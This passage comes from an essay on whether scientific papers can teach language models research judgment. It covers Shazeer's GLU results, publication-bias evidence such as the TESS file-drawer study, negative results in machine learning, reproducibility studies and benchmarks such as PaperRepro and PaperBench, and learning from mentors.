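Shazeer trained eight versions of the model, five of them gated, and measured each one's error in predicting missing stretches of text. The standard version had an error of 1.677, and the gated versions ranged from 1.663 down to 1.633. SwiGLU came second with 1.636. Swish without the gate scored 1.683, no better than the standard function, so anyone judging Swish by that result might well have dropped it. Shazeer also trained each version four times for a shorter period to see how much results varied by chance, and the best gated versions beat the standard version by far more than that variation.

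"GLU Variants Improve Transformer" is more informative as evidence than most tidy accounts of research, because readers can see the alternatives and how they performed. But Shazeer doesn't say what made him expect gating to help, if he did expect it, or whether he tried other variants and left them out. In the conclusion, he doesn't explain why the new layers work and attributes their success, "as all else, to divine benevolence".

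In *Zen and the Art of AI Research* (2026), the AI researcher Jack Morris takes this as an acknowledgement that successful ideas are partly random. If so, the paper omits little, since there was no reasoning to report. But years of building such networks may also have given Shazeer a sense of which changes were worth trying, which he either could not put into words or did not think belonged in a paper. The text is consistent with both explanations, so a model trained on it could not learn whether the result came from good judgment or a lucky search.

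About six years later, Queiruga offered an explanation in *Divine Benevolence is an x²*. Multiplying two products of the same input creates a squared term, which helps a network approximate curves. In tests on functions of one variable, error fell with the cube of the number of parameters in gated networks but only with the square in ordinary ones, so doubling the parameters would cut the error to an eighth instead of a quarter. It is less certain whether this also explains the gains on language, since predicting text is a very different problem.

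Queiruga openly presents this as an explanation of a result others found by experiment. If Shazeer had thought of the squared term after seeing his results and put it in his introduction, the same experiments would have looked like confirmation of a theory. Readers would probably have found that paper more satisfying and come away with a false idea of how he came to run the experiments.

### In defence of the tidy paper

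Philosophers have long distinguished how scientists arrive at a claim from how they justify it. On this view, papers are meant to justify claims, and Medawar was wrong to fault them for not showing how scientists reached those claims. A doctor reading about a new drug needs to know whether the trial supports the conclusion. The order in which the researchers had their ideas rarely helps her, and an account of every wrong turn would make the argument harder to find and check. Schickore's *Genres of justification* surveys responses to the mismatch between laboratory work and published papers, including Medawar's and Knorr-Cetina's. She reports that most historians and philosophers agree that scientists present what they believe to be their strongest justifications in publications, not in the laboratory.

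Medawar held that a hypothesis begins as a guess, that there can be no method for making that guess, and that only the testing is strictly logical. On this view, it seems reasonable for a paper to concentrate on the testing, which readers can check.

Writing the paper can also be part of the research. Lavoisier wrote at least six drafts of a paper on respiration over at least six months, according to a collection of blog posts, *Posts Tagged ‘scientific communication’*. Holmes, who studied the drafts, concluded that the effort to set out ideas and evidence on paper led to new developments in the theory. So the final argument may contain reasoning that the scientist had not done at the bench, which even a perfect laboratory record would not include.

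The defence is strongest when the order of events does not affect the strength of the evidence. In the legal contracts example it had a large effect, and the reader needed to know about the other 19 tasks. Even if the defence were entirely right, papers would not be good teaching material for research judgment, because if they exist to show that a claim is justified, that is a reason to leave out how the researcher chose what to work on.

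### Outcomes without the choices

Training on papers therefore exposes a model to many well-argued conclusions but few decisions as they looked before the outcome was known. Suppose the researcher with two poor runs had persisted, lowered the learning rate (how far each training step changes the model) and succeeded on the third run. Her paper would give the learning rate in its methods section. A model could learn from this which setting suits the method, which is useful, but not that she nearly gave up or what persuaded her to try once more.

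A model trained on thousands of papers may also learn to give the wrong sort of reason. When asked why a project should use a technique, it can produce the justification a paper would offer. But a researcher deciding whether to try the technique needs to know how likely it is to work and what else she could do with the week.

Developers can use papers to train a model on some research choices by hiding the results. For example, they could show it Shazeer's eight versions without the scores, ask which will do best, and check its answer against the published table. This would train the model to predict outcomes, which is part of research taste. But Shazeer had already chosen the eight versions, and the table doesn't show when to stop looking for another. Developers also can't use this method on losing versions that an author left out of the table, or on failed projects that never became papers,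 because those results weren't published.

Other kinds of scientific writing preserve different things. Schickore notes that textbooks remove even more context than research articles do, and that a project may also produce conference reports, reviews and new research proposals. Scientists write proposals before they have the results, but proposals are hardly candid, because applicants have every reason to sound surer than they are. Knorr-Cetina found that scientists and funding agencies negotiate through many stages over what the problem is and how to turn it into research. Some researchers use blogs for what papers leave out. In *What I Want This Blog to Become*, one researcher who works on the reliability of machine-learning software plans to write about why a test design changed or a metric misled. A few candid public posts like these may teach a model more about making decisions than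 many polished papers, though the writers still choose which mistakes to describe. Code histories, which software tools record as the work proceeds, may preserve some of the changes that nobody thought worth describing.

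## How many failed experiments go unpublished, and does their absence mislead models?

A paper about a successful project leaves out much of what happened, but many failed projects never lead to a paper. Researchers call this publication bias, or the file drawer problem, after the place where the failures supposedly end up. Measuring it requires a list of experiments drawn up before anyone knew their results.

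*Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) uses such a list from the archive of TESS, a programme that runs survey experiments for social scientists with money from the US National Science Foundation. Reviewers pick the best proposed designs, and TESS runs them on representative samples of American adults. Every study had therefore passed a quality check before it began, and had enough participants that a small sample could not simply explain a null result. Franco and colleagues traced 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012, emailing the researchers behind more than 100 studies of which they could find no record. They called a result strong if the data supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses, null if all or most of the hypotheses went unsupported, and mixed otherwise.

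| Result | Studies | Never written up | Written up but unpublished | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 4 | 31 | 56 (62%) |
| Mixed | 82 | 10 | 32 | 40 (49%) |
| Null | 48 | 31 | 7 | 10 (21%) |

Researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results, so editors had no chance to reject them. Among the studies they did write up, the strength of the results had no significant relationship with publication. This doesn't prove that editors are indifferent to strength, because researchers may have written up only their most publishable nulls. Of 26 researchers who explained by email why they had written nothing, 15 thought a null result had no chance of publication and nine had given other projects priority. The other two had later published papers that supported their original hypotheses using smaller, less representative samples, while the stronger studies that had failed to support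 those hypotheses remained unpublished.

*Challenges in publishing null results in a journal*, part of a survey by the publisher Springer Nature, covers researchers who thought their null results were important to share but had not yet tried to publish them. Of these researchers, 69% thought journals were unlikely to accept the results.

Registered reports offer another way to measure the bias, because journals review their designs and decide whether to publish them before the results are known. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues think a plausible reason is that registered reports reduce publication bias, false positives or both. Psychologists may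 also choose the format for hypotheses they doubt, which would make the gap overstate the bias.

High rates of reported success are found in many disciplines besides psychology. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites Daniele Fanelli's survey of more than 4,600 papers from many disciplines, published between 1990 and 2007. The share reporting positive results was above 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005. But we can't work out how many experiments failed from such figures without also knowing how strongly publication favours success.

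### What a published success rate can reveal

Suppose a share p of experiments succeed, and that researchers publish successes at rate s and failures at rate f. The success rate among published experiments, q, is then

q = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

The same relation is simpler in odds, the ratio of successes to failures:

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × s/f.

Selection therefore multiplies the odds of success by s/f. In the TESS data, leaving out the mixed results, 65% of experiments succeeded, and the publication rates were 62% and 21%. The odds in print are about three times the true odds, and the success rate rises from 65% to 85%. The mixed results make a considerable difference. If they count as failures, strong results make up 41% of all the studies and 53% of the published ones. (Applying the 21% rate to mixed results as well would give about 67%, which is too high, because about half of the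 mixed results did get into print.)

A ratio of three may be unusually low. If ordinary psychology papers tested hypotheses as good as those in registered reports, the figures of 96% and 44% would imply a ratio of about 30, although some of that would come from researchers turning null results into positive ones during analysis. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used language models to extract data from about 100,000 political science articles. Fewer than 2% of the articles that relied on statistics reported only null findings in their abstracts. Using a simple model of publication, they estimate that significant results are between 10 and 100 times as likely as null ones to be published. They also found more acceptance of null results for randomised experiments, which may partly explain why TESS looks better.

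When 88% of published results are positive, the true success rate could be 88% if positive and null results are equally likely to be published, 71% if positive results are three times as likely, or 20% if they are 30 times as likely. A reader who knows this ratio can correct for it. TESS researchers published 56 strong and 10 null results, and a reader who also knew the two publication rates could work out that about 38 null results were missing. The reader still could not tell which ideas those 38 studies had tested, or whether they failed because a theory was wrong or because the survey question was badly worded.

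How much this matters for research judgment depends on the decision. A researcher deciding whether to abandon a method after two poor runs needs to know how often such methods work, so a correct overall rate would help her. It would not help her choose between two methods if publication favours success equally in every area, because correcting for that lowers every estimate without changing their order. The published order can be wrong when selection differs between areas. Suppose one kind of method works 30% of the time and its successes are ten times as likely to be published as its failures, while another kind works 50% of the time and its successes are only twice as likely to be published. The published success rates would be 81% and 67%, and someone relying on them would choose the worse kind.

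### Negative results in machine learning

No one seems to have followed a fixed set of machine-learning projects from start to finish, as Franco and colleagues did with survey experiments. The closest evidence comes from one subfield, which uses neural networks to solve the equations that describe fluids. Standard numerical methods already solve these equations, so the main attraction of a neural network is speed.

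McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, tried to find every article that compared the speed of machine learning with that of standard solvers. Of the 82 they found, 76 (93%) reported that machine learning did better and four that it did worse. They then checked whether the 76 favorable comparisons were fair. A standard solver can run much faster if it is allowed to be less accurate, so a fair test must hold either accuracy or running time equal, and it must use an efficient standard method. Of the 76, 60 (79%) failed to meet these criteria and so had used a weak baseline. McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method did better in seven. In one of the other three, machine learning's speed-up fell from a thousandfold to sevenfold.

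Weak comparisons make failures look like successes, which misleads a reader more than a missing paper does. But McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers leave failures out. Of 60 articles using a popular technique that specialists know to be slower than standard methods on these problems, only 8% mentioned relative speed in the abstract and only 12% mentioned it anywhere. Among the 76 articles that claimed to beat standard methods, 80% mentioned it in the abstract. Reading the 60 articles in full would recover few of the missing comparisons. McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence of reporting bias, not proof, and the pattern may not hold in other parts of machine learning.

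In *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue that failed experiments go unpublished throughout the field, but they give no count. (They acknowledge that some of their own papers have been rejected for uncompetitive results.) They define a negative result as a method's failure to predict significantly better than existing methods on a relevant set of problems. They distinguish new methods that fail to beat the best existing ones from established methods that turn out worse than people thought, and say that the second kind of result is easier to publish. One famous example of the second kind is a 1994 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, which explained why the recurrent networks of the time were hard to train and led to a new design that avoided the difficulty.

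A model trained on the literature can therefore learn a lot about the weaknesses of famous methods, but much less about new ideas that never worked. Knowing about those failed ideas is more useful for deciding whether to try a new one. A model also cannot safely treat the absence of a paper as a sign that an idea failed. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) points out that a leading conference rejected the original paper on knowledge distillation, a way of training small models to imitate large ones that later became standard.

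Successful papers disclose some failures. In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one part of a working system and measure its performance again, so readers can see which parts made no difference. In limitations sections, authors describe where their finished method does badly. Occasionally they also list changes they tried that didn't work, as Joseph Redmon and Ali Farhadi did in 2018 for an image-recognition system they were improving. Karl and colleagues note that these changes were fairly small and that Redmon and Farhadi did not analyse them in depth. All these disclosures concern alternatives close to a method that succeeded. A model can learn from them which parts of a good system are unnecessary, but not what a whole project looks like when researchers should abandon it.

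### Do models inherit the bias?

Like Bisht and colleagues, Lee argues that models inherit the literature's bias towards success, but he says this is untested. He proposes giving models the starting information for several hundred completed clinical trials, asking how likely each trial was to succeed, and comparing the answers with the actual results. He expects the models to be too optimistic about the trials that failed.

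*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) tries to quantify the distortion with a "null result gap", the share of hypotheses in the literature that are presented as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, Chauhan uses 92% and 36%, which gives a gap of 0.56. The gap measures how far a reader would go wrong by believing everything in print. It does not measure how many failures are missing, because a field that published all its true successes and none of its failures would have a gap of zero. Chauhan also argues that AI systems for research make the bias about 2.18 times worse. That figure is the product of three assumed multipliers, 1.4 for retrieving papers, 1.3 for summarising them and 1.2 for evaluating the results. Chauhan bases them loosely on other studies and calls for direct measurement.

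Recent tests of models' forecasts do not show general optimism. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, ran an experiment similar to Lee's on 675 late-stage cancer trials. Four models gave average probabilities of completion between 66% and 71%, while 75% of the trials were completed. But completing a trial is different from showing that a drug works, and lack of efficacy was a stated reason for stopping in only about 16% of the trials that ended early. The models could also give the exact registry number for between 43% and 69% of the trials from the design alone, so some of their forecasts may have been based on recall.

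Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models results from related experiments and asked for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, such as whether a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene in a line of cancer cells. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tended to give probabilities that were too low. But Igoe and colleagues had arranged for exactly half of the hypotheses to be true, and most drugs probably don't affect most genes, so the models may have been applying a sensible real-world estimate to an artificial set. Still, a model that had only absorbed the success rate of published papers should have given probabilities that were too high.

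Models look lenient when they judge research plans. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, removed the results and asked 12 models whether the planned experiments could test the hypothesis. The models approved 74% of the proposals from papers that the conference's reviewers had rated as unsound. When told to reject anything not clearly strong, they approved only about 20% of these, but their approval of sound proposals also fell, from 92% to 36%. This leniency need not come from missing failures in the training data, since one instruction can reverse it. The benchmark also tests whether a plan is sound, which is different from whether it would succeed.

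Post-training also affects whether models lean towards optimism or pessimism. *OptimismBench* (2026) asked 16 models for the probabilities of success and of failure in the same scenarios, and used the mismatch to detect bias. Fourteen favoured good outcomes, while Anthropic's frontier models favoured bad ones. A comparison of models before and after post-training found that it reduced the bias in all five Qwen pairs and strengthened optimism in all four Llama pairs. Because post-training moved the two families in opposite directions, the published literature is not the only cause of the bias.

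The strongest sign of inherited bias is in the hypotheses that models propose. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the research question and background from recent preprints and asked them for hypotheses. They counted how often a model predicted that an expected effect would be absent. The human authors did this in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did it less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed such a hypothesis, none of the models did.

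Bao and colleagues suggest the file drawer as one possible cause. They also considered later training, which can make models sycophantic, but models without that training did not consistently propose more null hypotheses. A simpler explanation is that if the right answer is "no effect" less than 1% of the time, a model that always offers the most likely hypothesis will almost never give that answer, even if it has learned the true rate exactly. The comparison with humans is also uneven, since some authors may have predicted no effect only after finding none. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that authors had knowledge and preliminary results that the models lacked.

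Bao and colleagues also searched the abstracts of about 39 million papers in medicine and social science for null statements. The share of abstracts without any had been falling, but it rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If AI tools caused the rise, the next models will learn from a literature with even fewer negative findings. Bao and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI tools caused it, since researchers may have turned to different questions for other reasons.

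None of these studies varied the number of failures in a model's training data, which would be the direct test. In chemistry, according to Lee, Toniato and colleagues (2025) included failed reactions in a language model's training and found that it predicted reactions more accurately. This agrees with the earlier success of Raccuglia and colleagues with failed syntheses, though predicting the product of a reaction is a much narrower task than deciding whether a line of research is worth continuing.

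### When a failure says little

Lee's second proposed experiment would compare models given successful trials, failed trials, both, or both with an explanation of each failure. He expects the explanations to matter because failures differ in what they teach. He divides them into three types:

- Type A is a failure of method, such as a sample too small to detect the effect.
- Type B is a sound experiment that found nothing.
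- Type C is a failure where nobody can tell which of these happened.

Many failures in machine learning are probably of Type C, at least at first, because a bug in the code, a badly chosen learning rate and a bad idea can all produce the same disappointing number. Suppose that 30% of new methods are good, that a good method always shows an improvement when set up correctly, and that a bad one never does. A failed run then multiplies the odds that the method is good by the chance that a setup mistake would hide an improvement. If that chance is 5%, the probability that the method is good falls from 30% to 2%, but if it is 50%, the probability falls only to 18%. A second run with the same code adds little evidence, since the same bug would affect both runs.

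*A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) describes a detector of faked videos that analyses frequency patterns in the image. The detector seemed to do worse than its competitors, but the deficit disappeared when the researchers changed how they trained it. But when they trained the versions being compared in the same way, the frequency analysis still gave no detectable benefit. Someone who had recorded only the first result would have correctly decided against using the idea but misunderstood why the detector did badly.

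Karl and colleagues respond to the objection that negative results have little value because poor tuning or a faulty implementation might explain them. They argue that positive results can be just as fragile, since an improvement may depend on lucky settings or a favourable choice of data. That is true, but mistaken positive results get more scrutiny. Other people try to use a method that seems to work and may discover that it doesn't, while hardly anyone spends much time checking a method that its inventor gave up on.

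### Proposals for recording failures

Chauhan proposes databases of null results that AI systems could search and learn from. Each entry would give the hypothesis, the protocol, the outcome, the effect size and its uncertainty, a link to any preregistered plan, and the source of the record. Chauhan would also require developers of AI systems for research to disclose what share of their data is negative findings. These proposals would make failures easier to find, but the entries would leave out what a learner of research judgment most needs, such as how hard the researchers tried to make the method work, what they did to rule out a bug, and why they stopped.

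Such databases would also need researchers to fill them in. Machine learning already has workshops on negative results, but according to Karl and colleagues, an online journal for such results had seen little activity in recent years. They suggest several changes that would require less of authors. Winners of machine-learning competitions could describe what they tried before their winning solution, since they have nothing to lose by admitting what failed. Reviewers could judge a paper's idea and experimental design before seeing the results, much as they do for registered reports. Karl and colleagues advise conferences not to reward authors for including a section on failures, because some would invent failures.

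Lee does not want researchers to publish every failed attempt, because many careless reports could be worse than leaving failures unreported, as happens now. He would let each field decide which failures are worth recording, though he thinks a sound experiment that found no effect almost always is. That seems sensible for human readers, who have little time and cannot check every report. But a language model can read far more, and even a careless report shows what someone thought worth trying and when they gave up. It is unknown whether reading such reports would improve a model's judgment, and research agents sometimes repeat failures already in their own records.

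## What do failures to reproduce machine-learning papers show?

A machine-learning paper describes a method and reports how well it did, so other people can try to reproduce the result. Many of these attempts fail. One explanation is that the authors left out something they knew, such as a setting the method needs to work. But an attempt can also fail because results vary by chance, or because the original claim was false. A failure is evidence of unwritten know-how only if an omitted detail caused it.

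Chance alone can cause many failures to reproduce a result. Suppose a new method is one point better on average than an old one, and each method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point. Someone who gets every detail right and runs each method once will still see no improvement about 24% of the time. With five runs of each, the chance of seeing no average improvement falls to about 6%.

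Running the authors' code often shows which explanation is right. If the code produces the published result but a careful rewrite from the paper does not, the paper has probably left something out. If the result changes a lot with the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, the authors may have been lucky. If the code reproduces the published result but the method's advantage disappears when the competing method is properly tuned, the claim of superiority was false, as in the cases of weak baselines that McGreivy and Hakim found.

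### Rebuilding methods from the page

Edward Raff (2019) tried to reimplement the algorithms in 255 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code, and succeeded with 63.5%. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, report that the rate rose to 84% after Raff contacted the authors. This suggests that many of the missing details were what Collins calls relational knowledge, which the authors could have written down and could still explain when asked. Gundersen and colleagues also suspect that 63.5% is too high for the whole field, because Raff spent years on a fairly narrow range of methods and implementing one may have made the next easier. If so, he learned some of what the papers left out through practice.

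Reinforcement-learning results can depend heavily on details that seem too small to report. Peter Henderson and colleagues (2018) trained one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. They also compared several public implementations of the same algorithm and found large differences in performance that chance could not easily explain.

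Logan Engstrom and colleagues (2020) examined why PPO, a popular algorithm, did better than its predecessor, TRPO. PPO's inventors had presented their main idea as a new way to limit how much each update changes the model. Engstrom and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from small choices in the code, such as how it scaled rewards and lowered the learning rate during training. The inventors had described these choices as minor details or left them out of the paper. Someone working from the paper alone would therefore have struggled to match PPO's performance and, more importantly for research taste, would have misjudged which idea was worth building on.

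### Twenty-two attempts

Gundersen and colleagues selected 30 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight that required data or hardware they could not get, and spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the other 22.

| What the authors had shared | Reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

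The team completed every experiment for only three papers. The main obstacle was time for 12 of the others, missing code for four, and unclear writing for three. These obstacles don't explain why some of the results the team did get disagreed with the paper. A lack of time may also partly reflect gaps in the paper, because rebuilding a method takes longer when readers have to work out decisions the paper leaves open.

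The team recorded 69 problems, of which 24 were ambiguous descriptions of the method, the experiment or the implementation. Six papers did not give all their settings, but the team still reproduced about two-thirds of those at least partly. In five cases the dataset online did not match the one in the paper, and in four the authors had not described how they divided the data for training and testing. The team reproduced none of the papers with either of these data problems. With only 22 papers the difference may be a coincidence, but it makes sense. An experienced reader can guess a reasonable learning rate and then adjust it, but she can't work out which examples the authors set aside for testing.

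Gundersen and colleagues were surprised that poor code documentation was not associated with failure to reproduce a paper's results. But they could find most documentation problems only in the seven papers with shared code. They reproduced six of those, so the problems were almost bound to look harmless. For two papers they got no result because they could not work out what to do. They don't know whether the articles lacked detail or they themselves lacked the background to fill in what was missing.

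The same study reviews evidence for the other causes of failure. Belz and colleagues (2021) found that when researchers repeated language-processing experiments under the same conditions, the results were worse than the original more often than they were better. If the original results had been typical, worse and better results would have been about equally common. The imbalance would be expected if authors tend to publish their luckier runs. Lucic and colleagues (2018) tested several successors to a well-known method for generating images and found no evidence that any consistently beat it, despite their inventors' claims.

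Failures are also common when authors supply their code and data. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) used a language model to work through 4,452 packages of code and data from economics journals. The model flagged discrepancies with the published findings in 3,460 articles or their appendices. Some discrepancies may be trivial, but missing code cannot explain so many of them. A failure rate alone is therefore weak evidence of how much know-how papers omit.

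### Recovering the omitted decisions

A more direct approach is to see which omitted details an AI agent can work out, and from what. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, built a system called PaperRepro for this purpose. They treat the code behind a paper as a set of decisions, Φ, such as which components to use and how to prepare the data. They write R ⊢ φ if an agent can correctly determine the decision φ from the resources R, and define four sets of resources, each containing the one before:

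- R₀ is the paper alone.
- R₁ adds the papers it cites, with their code.
- R₂ adds feedback from running the reproduction, such as error messages, training logs and scores.
- R₃ adds papers, code and feedback from a wider group of projects with similar working practices.

Tacit knowledge is then the set

K = {φ ∈ Φ : R₀ ⊬ φ and R₃ ⊢ φ},

the decisions that the agent cannot determine from the paper but can determine from all the resources together. Li and colleagues divide it using Collins's names. They call a decision relational if the cited code is enough to settle it, somatic if the agent also needs feedback from running the program, and collective if it needs the wider group of projects.

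This definition of tacit knowledge excludes any decision that an agent cannot work out even from R₃, so PaperRepro's success cannot show how much know-how is unrecoverable. The same paper would also involve less tacit knowledge for a model that already knows the field's habits, because that model could settle more decisions from the paper alone.

To choose which cited papers to learn from, PaperRepro has five language-model reviewers rank those with public code by relevance, and keeps the few that rank consistently high. It then sorts the target paper's components into those it can copy from cited work, those it must adapt and those it must write from scratch, and assembles a first version. In recommendation and time-series tasks, more than 70% of the code in this version came from cited work.

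Next, the system runs the program, compares the results with the paper's, and edits the code, repeating these steps until the difference is small enough or the budget runs out. Finally, it consults general lessons that it compiled earlier by reproducing a training set of 191 papers, grouped by similarity. It kept the patterns that recurred in about half of the papers in a group and improved reproductions of separate validation papers.

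Li and colleagues tested PaperRepro on 40 papers released since the start of 2025. They measured the gap between the agent's code and the official code as the difference in performance divided by the larger of the two figures, and counted code that did not run as a gap of 100%. The average gap was 10.04%, compared with 34.72% for the best earlier system using the same language model. It ranged from 3.27% for long-term forecasting to 25.44% for detecting anomalies in time series. They also removed one component at a time:

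| Version of PaperRepro | Gap, recommendation (%) | Gap, time series (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10.77 | 9.94 |
| Without analysing what to copy or adapt | 21.77 | 25.44 |
| Without general lessons | 36.88 | 38.66 |
| Without selecting relevant cited papers | 44.33 | 47.66 |
| Without feedback from running the code | 49.55 | 52.33 |

Feedback from running the code mattered most, but some of its benefit may have come from ordinary debugging, because one crash counts as a complete failure. Fixing a typing error in one's own program does not recover anything the original authors knew.

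"Somatic" is also a misleading name for this feedback. Collins meant skill held in the body, but the feedback concerns decisions such as the shape of a table of numbers or a training schedule. The authors could have written most of these decisions down in a line each, which would make them relational in his sense. The closest match to a somatic skill is judging from a training log whether a program is working, which is much like reading a loss curve. But the agent gets the log as text, and running the program gives it new information, not a bodily skill. "Collective" is misleading too, because PaperRepro writes its general lessons down and passes them to other models, which also improve, whereas Collins sees no way to make collective knowledge explicit.

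A more serious limitation is that PaperRepro is given the result it is supposed to reproduce. It can keep changing settings until the numbers agree, and may arrive at settings the authors never used. Experts recruited by Li and colleagues rated the faithfulness of its code at 8.49 out of 10 on average, against 6.23 for the earlier system, so the agreement is probably not just luck. But if the published claim were false, the system would still try to reproduce it, because it has no step for checking whether the paper is wrong.

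### Where agents stand now

The best-known test of reproducing papers from their text is *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), in which agents try to rebuild 20 recent machine-learning papers from scratch. The papers' authors helped divide the work into 8,316 separately graded requirements. The best agent scored 21.0%, lower than people with machine-learning doctorates. The agents also received clarifications that the original authors had helped write, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new research agent benchmark Paperbench*. These clarifications supply some of the details the papers omit, so a high score does not show that an agent could have found those details itself.

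In August 2026, Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, published PaperBench scores of 93.0 for its own Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. These scores cannot be compared with the 21.0% because they come from Code-Dev, a lighter version that assesses whether the code implements the paper correctly, without running it or checking the results (*What Makes AI Research Replicable?*, 2025). Grading a single run of all 20 papers on the full version costs about $832, according to *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026). The Code-Dev scores show that agents can now turn a paper into plausible code, but they do not cover the stage at which PaperRepro recovered the most.

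CORE-Bench gives agents the original code and asks them to install it, run it and answer questions about the output. When its creators built it, the top score was around 20%. In December 2025 they declared it solved, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78%, or 95% once they had corrected the grading. They removed one task because its dataset was no longer online, which shows that some reproductions fail for reasons unrelated to know-how, chance or false claims. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) notes that the tasks come from CodeOcean, a platform for sharing runnable research code, and so favour projects that already work. Code contains the settings that papers omit, so success on CORE-Bench is almost no evidence of whether agents can recover those settings.

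Agents do much worse on a newer test that requires complete reproductions across the sciences. *PaperBenchX* (2026) requires an agent to submit a package that others can run from a clean start, and uses a hidden rubric to score the evidence it produces. According to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！* (2026), the best model tested, GPT-6 Astra, fully reproduced 13 of the 93 papers. The outlet explains that a matching number is not enough, because an agent can reach one with the wrong physical model or with a simulation that has not settled on a stable answer. The same worry applies to any system that measures its success by how closely it matches a published number.

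### From settings to problems

PaperRepro shows that an agent can recover many decisions that a paper leaves out. These decisions are implementation know-how, the knowledge of how to make a chosen experiment work. Research taste includes choosing the experiment, and the resources that helped PaperRepro are much less useful for that. Researchers on related projects publish their settings, which an agent can copy, but seldom the ideas they decided against. Running an experiment shows how one method performed, but not what a different project would have achieved in the same time. A researcher working on something new also has no published result to aim for.

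Someone reproducing a published method also knows that it probably works. In the earlier example, where a setup mistake hid a good method's improvement half the time, one failed run left an untested method with only an 18% chance of being good, so giving up might be sensible. If publication had already made someone 90% sure that a method was good, the same failure would lower that only to 82%, and she should look for the mistake. An agent trained to reproduce successful papers would therefore learn to persist, which is often the wrong habit for testing one's own ideas.

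Hughes (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, thinks the two kinds of work are closer than this suggests. Replicators usually find that the paper left out details, and they must form and test hypotheses about them, much as in open-ended research. Hughes used replication tasks to train Faraday, a fairly small model that directs coding agents, and it did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replications it had not seen. He is right that replication exercises part of research taste. When a result comes out too low, the replicator has to decide which of ten possible causes to check first, which is a choice of experiment. But beating larger models at replication does not show that Faraday has become better at choosing a problem.

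Some recent tests go beyond reproduction. *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max* (The Decoder) describes a run in which Qwen3.8-Max received a paper without code, reproduced its six main results, and then tried 18 ideas of its own. It beat the paper's method by 2.7 points on AIME24, a set of mathematics problems. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports on FrontierCS 2, whose creators delete the central contribution from a paper's code and ask an agent to write something better. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of 48 papers. These agents had to find ideas that worked, not just fill in missing settings. But human researchers had already found problems where progress was possible, and the agents could measure each attempt against a known result.

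Agents given more freedom can do good engineering and still show poor judgment. R&D World describes agents that spent six days and up to $3,000 on a research project. They reviewed the literature, wrote code and ran experiments capably, but kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and their papers received scores of reject and strong reject.

Reproduction could test more of research judgment if some of the papers were wrong. An agent would then have to decide whether a disappointing result came from its own mistake, chance or a false claim, and when to stop looking for a mistake. REPRO-Bench, which covers social science, comes close by asking agents to rate how well a paper's main findings reproduce on a scale from 1 to 4. *PaperRepro* (2026) reports that a system with the same name as Li and colleagues', but unrelated to it, was 50.9% accurate on a revised 112-case version of the benchmark. Its accuracy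 fell from 75% on the easiest cases to 33% on the hardest.

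## Do students learn research judgment from their mentors?

A student who replicates a published method is practising on a project someone else chose. To learn to choose her own, she usually spends years under a supervisor, and eminent scientists tend to say they acquired their judgment this way. In *Scientific Elite*, the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman studied the careers of all the Americans who won Nobel Prizes between 1907 and 1972, and interviewed 41 of the 56 laureates then living in the United States. Those she interviewed put great weight on finding problems as well as solving them, and typically said they had learned to recognise an important problem during their training.

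The laureates remembered learning mostly standards from their mentors, not facts or techniques. One said that the chemist he trained under had led him to look for important things instead of working on "endless detail". Another learned in a European laboratory that an unimportant experiment is at least as hard to do as an important one. Many of their teachers were laureates too. Of 55 American laureates, 34 had worked when young under a total of 46 other Nobel prizewinners.

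In an interview for Web of Stories, a Belgian Nobel laureate compared research to a medieval craft, which people learn from a master and not from books. He could not say what the craft consisted of, but he thought it was no coincidence that so many laureates had worked with earlier ones. Viktor Dörfler and Colin Eden also came to emphasise the relationship between master and apprentice after holding open-ended conversations with laureates, a method they describe in an interview with Social Science Space (2019).

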